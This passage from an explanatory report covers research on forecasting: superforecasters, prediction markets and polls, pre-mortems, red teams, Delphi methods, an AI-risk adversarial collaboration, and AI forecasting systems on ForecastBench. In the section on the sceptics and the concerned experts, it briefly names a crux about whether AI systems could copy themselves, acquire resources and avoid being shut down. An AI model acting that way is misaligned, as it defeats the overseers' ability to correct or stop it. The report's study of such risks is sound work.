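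Luck does not explain much of the superforecasters' first-year success. If it had been mostly luck, they would have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that for two years in a row they did not. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also found that individual skill was consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped to predict it.

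Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of regular teams. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6, and answered 95 questions each, compared with 61. A company that wants similar results would need several hours a week from people who are probably already its busiest.

### Prediction markets against prediction polls

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the market's forecast is about 30%. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and receive scores for accuracy, and the organiser combines their answers.

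*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a randomised trial comparing prediction markets with forecasting polls, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The team polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions.

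An invented example shows how the three adjustments work. Three people forecast 30%, 30% and 40% two months ago, and two others forecast 60% and 70% this week. The simple average is 46%. Recency weighting, in its strictest form, drops the three old forecasts, which raises the average to 65%. If the person who said 70% has a much better record and counts three times as much as the person who said 60%, performance weighting raises it to 67.5%. Recalibrating with the earlier extremising formula and a power of 1.5 then gives 75%. Recency weighting corrects for people who haven't looked at the news, performance weighting for people who are usually wrong, and recalibration for the caution of people who each hold only part of the evidence.

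The Good Judgment Project estimated the sizes of these adjustments for its fourth season from data on the first three, as *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains. In ordinary teams, the best settings used only the most recent 20% of forecasts, gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a middling one, and applied an extremising power of 1.5. For superforecasters, the power was 1.32 and the average used the most recent 73% of forecasts, presumably because people who update often leave fewer outdated forecasts.

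That season, 136 questions gave the project a test on which it had not fitted the settings. It compared ordinary and elite forecasters in both systems:

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll with all three adjustments | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The elite groups had 122 traders and 139 poll members, and the ordinary groups were more than three times as large. Elite forecasters still reduced the error by 21% overall. The difference between markets and polls could have been due to chance. The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to markets or polls, but elite forecasters had largely chosen their system or stayed in a familiar one, so the comparison between markets and polls is weaker for the elite groups.

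A simple average of the elite poll scored 15% better than the fully adjusted ordinary poll, which puts its score at about 0.17. The three adjustments together improved the elite poll by roughly a tenth, to 0.156. Atanasov and colleagues compare the full package of adjustments with the simple average, so the improvement can't be divided between recency, performance and recalibration. These results suggest that an organisation should focus on choosing good forecasters before refining the formula that combines their forecasts.

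Polls may also have done better in the earlier trial because of the kind of market they were compared with. Its traders could only trade with one another, which works badly when few people are trading. The fourth-season market used an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and moves it after each trade. With the project's settings, buying 100 shares at $50 pushed the price to $59.87. When the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to the two kinds of market in the third season, the automated one was more accurate, especially on questions with little trading. An automated market maker is therefore probably the better choice for a market among a few dozen colleagues.

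Organisations can use prediction markets and polls together. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. The prices evidently did not reflect everything the traders knew.

A later comparison favours superforecasters over a real-money market, but Good Judgment, which published it, was testing its own forecasters. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares them with the betting site Polymarket on decisions by four central banks. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. Daily forecasts about the same meeting all depend on one decision, so the comparison contains far fewer than 1,756 independent tests.

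### Less noise, or more information?

In 2021, Satopää and colleagues applied their model of bias, information and noise to the tournament data, and attributed most of the gain from training, teams and grouping top performers to lower noise. Noise can make a forecaster look overconfident, so this result is compatible with the finding that training reduced overconfidence, even though people usually think of overconfidence as a bias. Suppose the evidence supports 70% on every question, and a forecaster says 50% on half of them and 90% on the rest, at random. Her average forecast is right, but the events she calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. Her expected penalty on the usual Brier scale is 0.25, the same as if she said 50% every time, compared with 0.21 if she always said 70%.

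If training mainly reduces noise, organisations that already pool many forecasts should expect less from it than the individual scores suggest. The first-year gain from 0.42 to 0.38 equals 0.02 on the usual scale. If the whole gain came from reducing noise that is independent between people, the average of two people's forecasts would improve by 0.01 and the average of ten people's by only 0.002. Training would then improve the forecasts of a two-person safety team much more than the averaged forecasts of a 200-person department.

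The advantage of selecting elite forecasters, by contrast, remained even after averaging. Atanasov and colleagues split the fourth-season scores into calibration and discrimination. The elite and ordinary polls had almost the same calibration error, 0.009 and 0.008, but discrimination was 0.44 for the elite poll and 0.37 for the ordinary one. If the ordinary forecasters' only problem had been independent noise, averaging hundreds of their forecasts should have removed nearly all of it. The superforecasters probably had better information as well, if only because they checked the news more often.

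### Would it work for AI capabilities?

These results should apply best to short-range questions about measurable performance. A laboratory can write dozens of questions each quarter about how its next model will score on particular tests, and learn the answers within months. Its staff would then get the same kind of regular feedback as the volunteers. The training takes only an hour, so it would be worthwhile even if it produced half the measured gain.

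Safeguards that take months to build depend on early forecasts, and the evidence that training improves these is mixed. Training improved first-week forecasts in the first year. In the second year, it still helped people who worked alone but did not help teams, which scored 0.40 in the first week with training and 0.38 without. The superforecasters already had a large lead in the first week, so selecting good forecasters looks like a more reliable way to get early warnings than training.

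Base rates are harder to find for AI than for elections or coups. In the intrusion example, the forecaster started at 33% because models had passed 4 of 12 comparable tests in time. If they passed 3 of the 4 most recent tests, she could defend 75% just as easily. She was trained to look for a comparison class, but her answer depends mostly on which one she picks. Colleagues who pick a different one will disagree with her even if they all follow the method well.

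A laboratory shouldn't copy the tournament's extremising power either. Its staff see many of the same internal results and may share a wrong starting assumption. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that extremising can make calibration worse in that situation. If everyone starts from 60% when the base rate is 30%, and nobody learns anything more, a power of 1.5 moves the group to 65%. The paper proposes asking each person to predict the others' average forecast, using the answers to estimate the shared starting point, and moving the group's forecast away from that point instead of from 50%. This method doesn't require past data, so it suits a team with few resolved questions.

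Performance weights require past data and a large pool of people to choose from. The top 2% of a laboratory with 200 staff is four people, and if the record is short, some of them will be there by luck. Asking who knows the subject best is a poor substitute for past data, since Moore and colleagues found that self-rated expertise had little relation to accuracy. However, their volunteers worked mostly from public news, and an engineer who has watched an unreleased model succeed has information that general skill can't replace.

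The team results are the least likely to hold inside a company. The volunteers were strangers who met only online, and their teams existed only to forecast. Moore and colleagues suspect that this is why discussion reduced overconfidence, when earlier research suggested that groups often make it worse. None of the volunteers stood to lose a budget or a launch date if a teammate's forecast was right. A laboratory could imitate these conditions by hiding names and mixing people from different departments, but the tournaments did not test whether that is enough among colleagues who already know each other.

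IARPA also avoided questions about events with a probability below 10%, but a laboratory may care a lot about whether a dangerous capability has a 3% or a 12% chance of arriving next quarter. The tournament's forecasters did worst when they were most certain. About 8% of their forecasts expressed complete certainty, and those were right only 84% of the time. If a laboratory's staff were wrong as often when they called a capability impossible, such capabilities would arrive 16% of the time, which is above the 10% at which the safeguards in the earlier example are worth building.

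## Experiments on pre-mortems, red teams and structured critique

Before a laboratory relies on its staff's view that a capability is impossible, it can ask them to explain how they might be wrong, or ask someone else to argue against the forecast. Armies, intelligence agencies and companies have used such procedures for decades, and psychologists have run experiments on many of them. Most of those experiments measured how many objections people raised or how confident they felt afterwards, and few checked whether their forecasts became more accurate.

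### A pre-mortem on one forecast

In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that its plan or forecast has failed and lists the reasons. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure for projects, and it needs only small changes for a forecast. Suppose six people on a laboratory's security team have agreed on a 5% chance that any model will pass their cyber test, by solving half of its 40 intrusion exercises, before 2028. In the pre-mortem, they would assume that a model had passed before then and list the reasons.

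1. The leader reads out the forecast, the rules for passing and the main evidence.
2. She announces that it is late 2027 and a model has passed. An ordinary review would ask what might go wrong, but she asks what did.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with whoever is in charge of the forecast, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
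5. The person in charge reviews the list.

In a pre-mortem, one person might write that a rival developer let its model work on each exercise for a week, and another that the exercises leaked into the training data. The engineer who built the test might admit that ten of the exercises are easier than she intended. Klein describes a similar admission on a military software project. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said during the pre-mortem that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers, it turned out, already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

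In Klein's version, the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. A forecasting team has no plan, so it has to decide whether the list should change its probability. The Uncertainty Project, a site for practitioners, suggests, as an optional step, estimating the probability of each bad outcome on the list. Adding up those estimates would be a mistake. Five reasons at 4% each add up to 20%, but a week-long run and an easy set of exercises could both contribute to the same pass. The original 5% also covered any reason the team had already thought of. It would be better to pick out the new reasons and estimate how much each one changes the odds.

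The exercise also biases the forecast towards the imagined outcome. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain a future event then consider it more likely, even if they have learned nothing new about it. If this effect alone moved the team from 5% to 12%, the forecast would exceed the 10% threshold in the earlier example, and the laboratory would build safeguards that the evidence did not justify. One precaution is to repeat the exercise for the opposite outcome, with the leader announcing that 2028 has begun and no model has passed.

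### Where the 30% figure comes from

People often recommend the pre-mortem by claiming that it improves prediction by 30%. The figure comes from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. According to Klein's article, they found that imagining a future event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it.

In *The premortem*, Collins compares this sentence with the original study and finds it overstated. Mitchell and colleagues asked some people to explain an event that had certainly happened and others to explain one that might happen. Those who took the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study does not support the word "correctly" or any claim about prediction. If a team would normally list ten ways for its forecast to fail, the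 result suggests that it would list thirteen after a pre-mortem, though the extra three could be valuable or worthless.

### Trials of the pre-mortem

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. The study measured only confidence, so it cannot show whether lower confidence in the plan was justified.

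The recovery in confidence makes sense for people who have just repaired a plan. But listing five ways a model could pass a test does not make any of them less likely, so forecasters should be suspicious if their confidence returns after they discuss the list.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a possible security breach. Imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the pre-mortem had about the same effect on individuals as on groups, but a trial this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

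*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field trial that measured performance as well as plans. In small teams, 48 army officer cadets at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar physical challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to finish the course. A later analysis, apparently of the same trial but with 52 cadets, also found fewer fouls and less fixation.

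The cadets could act on anything they identified in the exercise. For example, a team that expects to lose its footing can take another route. Forecasters can't prevent a rival's breakthrough by foreseeing it, so they can only revise their forecast. The trial is therefore good evidence for using pre-mortems on a laboratory's safety plans, but weaker evidence for using them on its forecasts.

It is also unclear how much the pre-mortem's results depend on pretending that the failure has already happened. Later experiments at the same university compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who assessed a plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 who assessed a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons.

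Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing the pre-mortem against real events. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and taught each team either the pre-mortem or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks its planners had missed.

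A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more of the risks that the real project had missed. Gallop says in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it had no clear advantage in the others. But the teams did not have to say how likely each risk was, so a team could match the real project's history by listing every disaster it could think of, which would be useless as a forecast.

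The pre-mortem can also make people less willing to blame themselves. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran four experiments in which a total of 2,345 people predicted results in basketball play-offs, fantasy football, a health goal or their own score on a set of anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. The comparison groups imagined doing well, imagined a result that could be good or bad, or did nothing extra.

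Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure blamed more of it on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely to act, for example by looking up more information or changing their prediction. A security team could easily fill its list with surprises at rival laboratories and never write "we ignored our own test results". The leader could guard against this by asking everyone for at least one reason for failure that the team could have discovered before making the forecast.

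### Considering the opposite and listing unknowns

A forecaster can also challenge her own answer by thinking of reasons it might be wrong, without imagining a failure. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of the one they chose. Writing down a reason against the chosen answer improved their calibration, while writing down a reason for it made little difference. The answers could be checked, but the questions were about facts rather than future events. Hoch (1985) applied the idea to forecasting and found that business students predicted the results of their own job searches more accurately after thinking of reasons things might go badly.

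Lowering confidence only helps forecasters who are too confident. If a forecaster says 90%, moving her to 80% lowers her expected Brier penalty by 0.01 when the evidence supports 80%, but raises it by 0.01 when the evidence supports 90%. A useful technique therefore has to lower confidence where it is too high.

Walters, Fernbach, Fox and Sloman tested two ways to reduce overconfidence in a 2017 study, which one of them describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*. In one experiment, people answering multiple-choice questions wrote down either two pieces of missing information that would have helped them or two reasons why an answer they had rejected could be right. A control group's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for people who listed missing information and 18 points for those who considered another answer.

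The next experiment covered nine topics, including some on which people tended to be underconfident. Listing unknowns lowered confidence only on the topics where people were overconfident. Considering another answer lowered confidence about equally on all the topics, so it would have made some well-calibrated people less well calibrated. This is a better reason to prefer listing unknowns than the two-point difference in the first comparison.

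For the cyber forecast, the list might include how much computing power rivals will use on each attempt and whether anyone outside the laboratory has seen the exercises. The team can then look for the answers. The list will probably help less with questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a new training method will work, because the experiments used questions whose answers already existed.

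*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* reports ten preregistered experiments in which asking people for probabilities across the whole range of outcomes usually increased their overconfidence. Hu and Simmons had expected this technique, which looks like another way to make forecasters consider alternatives, to reduce it. In one experiment, American football fans guessed how many points a team would score. Some then divided 100% among eight ranges of points, from "6 points or fewer" to "43 points or more". Everyone finished by estimating the chance that their guess was within five points of the result.

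On average, people estimated a 60.5% chance that their guess was close enough to the right answer, but only 37.7% of guesses were. Dividing probability among ranges of possible answers raised people's estimates by about four percentage points compared with making a guess alone. In another experiment, with 1,816 people, assigning these probabilities raised confidence but not accuracy, whether people did it before or after giving their best guess. Most people put more than half of the probability on the three ranges nearest their guess, and apparently took this as confirmation that they had been right.

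Earlier research had favoured asking people to divide probabilities among ranges of values, because the 90% ranges calculated from their answers were wider. Hu and Simmons found the same widening but doubt that it reflects real uncertainty. In two experiments, they asked some people to tick the ranges they thought possible before dividing up the probabilities. More than 60% of those people then gave some probability to ranges they had not ticked.

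Other prompts did little better. Asking for second and third guesses tended to raise confidence. Ticking the possible ranges without giving probabilities lowered confidence slightly in one experiment and had no effect in two others. The participants were online volunteers, and the effect of dividing up probabilities shrank over successive questions, so staff who divide up probabilities every week may be less affected. An organisation still needs full ranges for planning and for scores such as the CRPS, but it cannot count on them to reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons suggest that an effective technique may have to persuade people that other outcomes are more likely than they thought.

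### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred view. Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis of the laboratory experiments found that people did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. Having someone develop a complete alternative from opposite assumptions, a related method, had no clear advantage over the unchallenged recommendation. Some experiments in this literature scored predictions against known answers, but used artificial tasks in which people predicted a number from a few cues. Others relied on ratings of how well people had analysed a business case.

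An assigned critic may be less useful than a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Real disagreement led to more and better solutions. The outcome was again the number and quality of ideas, not forecast accuracy, but a similar effect is plausible in forecasting. Colleagues can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the critic is playing a part, and an assigned critic has less reason to persist after the first reassuring answer. If one engineer at the laboratory believes that a model will pass the cyber test by 2028, she should probably present the case herself.

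A red team gives the critic's role to a whole group. AI developers often use the term for people who attack a model to expose unsafe behaviour, but a red team can also attack a forecast by looking for missing evidence, badly chosen base rates and loopholes in the question. Controlled trials that score forecasts with and without such an attack are hard to find. Armies and intelligence agencies have long used red teams, which shows that managers value them but not that the forecasts improved.

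Such trials need many questions. Suppose a red team improves the Brier score by 0.03 on average, and its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. An experimenter would need about 87 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or almost 800 if the average improvement were 0.01. A laboratory can still start recording forecasts before and after the red team's critique and scoring both. Over several years, it could learn whether the red team moves forecasts towards the outcome or just towards 50%.

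### Anonymous estimates and second rounds

Open argument gives an advantage to people who are senior or stubborn. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to remove this advantage by keeping answers anonymous. Experts give separate estimates, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

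Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The experts' estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody could check whether the final estimates were more accurate, and the experts might have converged simply because each could see where the middle of the group was.

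Other researchers tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed these trials and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. These counts do not measure the size of the improvements. Many participants were students answering factual questions, so a laboratory's experts might gain more or less.

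The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion between two private estimates. Suppose five analysts privately put the chance of a model passing the cyber test at 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 40%, an average of 15%. In the discussion, the analyst who said 40% explains that she thought a model could pass with hints from a person. The others point out that the rules forbid hints, and in the second round she privately says 12%. If nobody else changes their estimate, the average falls to 9.4%, just below the threshold for building the safeguards. If she had instead revealed a test result that the others had not seen, they would have had reason to move their estimates towards hers.

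Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol against real outcomes. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, which estimated 14 future quantities and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and both improved after the discussion and second round. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to clearing up ambiguous wording, as in the invented example. But they compared the same people's earlier and later answers, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

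### Competing hypotheses and written arguments

Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures for laying out evidence and assumptions so that others can check them. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every explanation she can think of, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. She keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

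Suppose a model's score on the intrusion exercises suddenly jumps, and the security team wants to know why before it changes its forecast:

| Evidence | Real gain in skill | Leaked exercises | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does equally well on new exercises | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Outside testers mark the same attempts and agree with the scores | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
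| The developer has announced a better training method | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The new exercises are evidence against a leak and the outside testers are evidence against lenient marking, so the remaining explanation is a real gain in skill. The announcement fits every explanation, though it might have impressed the team most. The table discards information, because a better training method would be more likely if the gain were real than if the exercises had leaked. It also doesn't show how often leaks happen or how to turn the result into a probability.

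Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the technique on intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, using a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts who had just learned the technique judged the usefulness of the evidence better than colleagues who used no set method, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers then reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging the results across analysts.

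After sponsoring the forecasting tournaments, IARPA funded a programme called CREATE to improve the reasoning in analysts' written reports. Its research teams built online systems in which groups shared evidence, criticised each other's arguments and wrote a joint report. One system, BARD, combined Delphi rounds with diagrams that calculate how each piece of evidence changes the probabilities. Korb and colleagues (2020) found that groups using BARD scored higher on invented problems than individuals using ordinary tools. The comparison changed both the software and the number of people, so it cannot show how much the structure contributed. Better-argued reports can help a manager decide whether to believe a forecast, but they do not show that the forecast will be right more often.

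### Sceptics and concerned experts on AI risk

All these methods assume that people will change their minds when they hear a good argument. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how far that holds for AI with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. After its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament exposed large disagreements, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups worked together in April and May 2023.

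In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned group, who were all experts in the field, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project, so Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

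The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would resolve by 2030. In an invented example, a concerned expert whose forecast is 20% gives a crux a 50% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 25% after a yes and 15% after a no. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% gives it a 1% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 10% after a yes and about 0.02% after a no. Either answer would shrink the gap between them from about 20 points to 15. Each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer to it.

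The real cruxes were much weaker. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after 2030, including how quickly AI would surpass human abilities and how well people would respond. The institute found some evidence that deeper differences in outlook also mattered, such as how much proof an extraordinary prediction needs. It found little sign that the groups had simply misunderstood each other.

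The two groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer time frame. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result because it means even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually. A manager who heard only the forecasts for 2100 might conclude that one group considered AI dangerous and the other did not, when much of the difference was about timing.

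The failure to agree does not show which group was wrong, because the forecasts are for 2100 and can't be scored yet. But it suggests that a laboratory should not expect a few meetings to settle a dispute about distant capabilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a way to map such a dispute that takes less effort. It applied an algorithm to arguments from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and, like the collaboration, found that people disagreed mainly about causes and predictions and less about morals. This method provides no way to ask a sceptic what result would move her from 0.12% to 10%, so a laboratory that wants cruxes for its own forecasts still has to bring together the people who disagree.

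## Tests of AI systems as forecasters and forecasting assistants

Hiring superforecasters to answer a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a late 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. AI systems can answer the same question within hours. In a 2025 survey of people who enter AI forecasting bots in tournaments, the most successful spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, a laboratory could update its forecast of every dangerous capability each day, if the forecasts were accurate enough to use.

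### How an AI forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The system gives a yes/no question to several agents, which are separate runs of a language model that can search the news. Each agent runs a search, uses the results to choose the next one, and finishes with a probability and a written explanation. The agents have no access to each other's work.

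In an invented example, three agents forecast whether any model will pass the laboratory's cyber test by March. One finds that few models have passed similar tests and forecasts 10%. Another gives more weight to a recent product announcement and forecasts 20%. The third finds a news report of a model passing and forecasts 90%. The average is 40%. A supervisor, also a language model, reads the three explanations, notices the conflict and runs its own searches. It finds that the news report was about an easier test and settles on 20%.

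The last step is Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another. Developers fit both constants to earlier forecasts with known outcomes. If the added constant is zero, Platt scaling raises the odds to a power. A power of 1.5 would turn a forecast of 20% into 11%.

Most of this copies what human groups do. The separate agents correspond to forecasters who work alone before anyone averages their answers. The supervisor serves the same purpose as the discussion in the IDEA protocol, which exposed one analyst's misreading of the rules, but the agents cannot reply or revise their forecasts. Platt scaling is a form of extremising, but Alur and colleagues think the caution it corrects here comes from how developers train language models to answer people, rather than from missing evidence, so that a model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%.

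The supervisor's instructions strongly affect its accuracy. When the researchers asked a model to weigh all the forecasts and choose a final probability, it was substantially less accurate than a simple average because it gave outliers too much weight. It did better when they told it to find the disagreements and search for facts that could settle them, so the benefit seems to come from new information, as with human critics.

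Later work from Bridgewater and MIT suggests that recalibration doesn't always help. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 on 1,587 questions. Averaging ten runs improved its Brier score by 6.6%, but Platt scaling, a recalibration method, made the score 1.7% worse. An organisation should therefore test recalibration on its own system's past forecasts before using it.

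Yuan and colleagues also trained a small model to revise forecasts of related events together, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. This reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Making the probabilities consistent by arithmetic alone improved the score by only 2.8%, and the trained model improved it by about the same amount when it couldn't read the explanations behind the forecasts. Contradictions therefore seem most useful as a sign that one of the explanations contains a mistake.

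### How past events leak their answers

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened. But a person may remember the outcome, and a language model's training data may include it. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't reliably solve the problem. Search tools can also reveal the outcome, because a web page with an old date may contain later updates.

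Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how startups wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and rerun the same questions with different instructions. This is an easy way to improve a bot, but wiping its memory can't erase what the underlying model learned in training, so the method is safest for events that happened after the training data end.

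Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that the choice of questions can give away answers. If a test set contains only resolved questions, and one of them asks whether a model will pass an exam by 2030, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not have resolved yet.

Even a few leaked answers can matter when scores are close. On two rounds of past questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 and the median superforecaster forecast had 0.111. If 3% of the answers had leaked and the system had scored perfectly on those questions, its score on the rest would be 0.111, erasing its lead. Alur and colleagues found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and they claim only that the system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They also tested it on 64 market questions that were still open, so their answers could not have leaked. Its accuracy was close to the market's, but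 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate.

An earlier claim, made by Phan and colleagues in 2024, held up less well. They reported that a language model had beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, scoring 0.093 to the crowd's 0.095 (lower is better). But the model scored 0.100 before recalibration, and the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, could not reproduce the result on a different set of questions.

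### ForecastBench and the parity claim

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids leaks by asking only about future events. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. They expected models to catch up around November 2026 if the trend in their scores continued, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

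The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the startup Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, an overall gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. The test therefore did not detect a difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but it can't show that they are equally accurate. The institute also warned that the intervals overlapped substantially.

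Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty to compare them. In the IARPA tournaments, superforecasters worked in teams and updated often, which probably made them more accurate. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

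Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions are easy to answer by extrapolation. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment, but its examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system that can quickly look up goals and temperatures has an advantage on both. A laboratory forecasting next quarter's benchmark scores faces roughly this kind of question, but it has much less to extrapolate from when it asks whether an untried training method will work.

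The most serious criticism is that a system could score well on market questions by copying the market's price. The prompt for these questions can include the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. An organisation with access to the same market would learn nothing from a forecast that repeated its price.

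*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, estimates the value of copying on ForecastBench's index, where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
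| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better to submit the market price they saw unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. Even copying that later price would score only 72.3, so copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters could also see the market price.

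Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters' score was 0.017 better (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), based on only 57 resolved market questions. Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, so its lead may partly be luck. The evidence supports treating the best systems as useful additions to a market price, and most others as worse than the price alone.

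### Metaculus's tests against professionals

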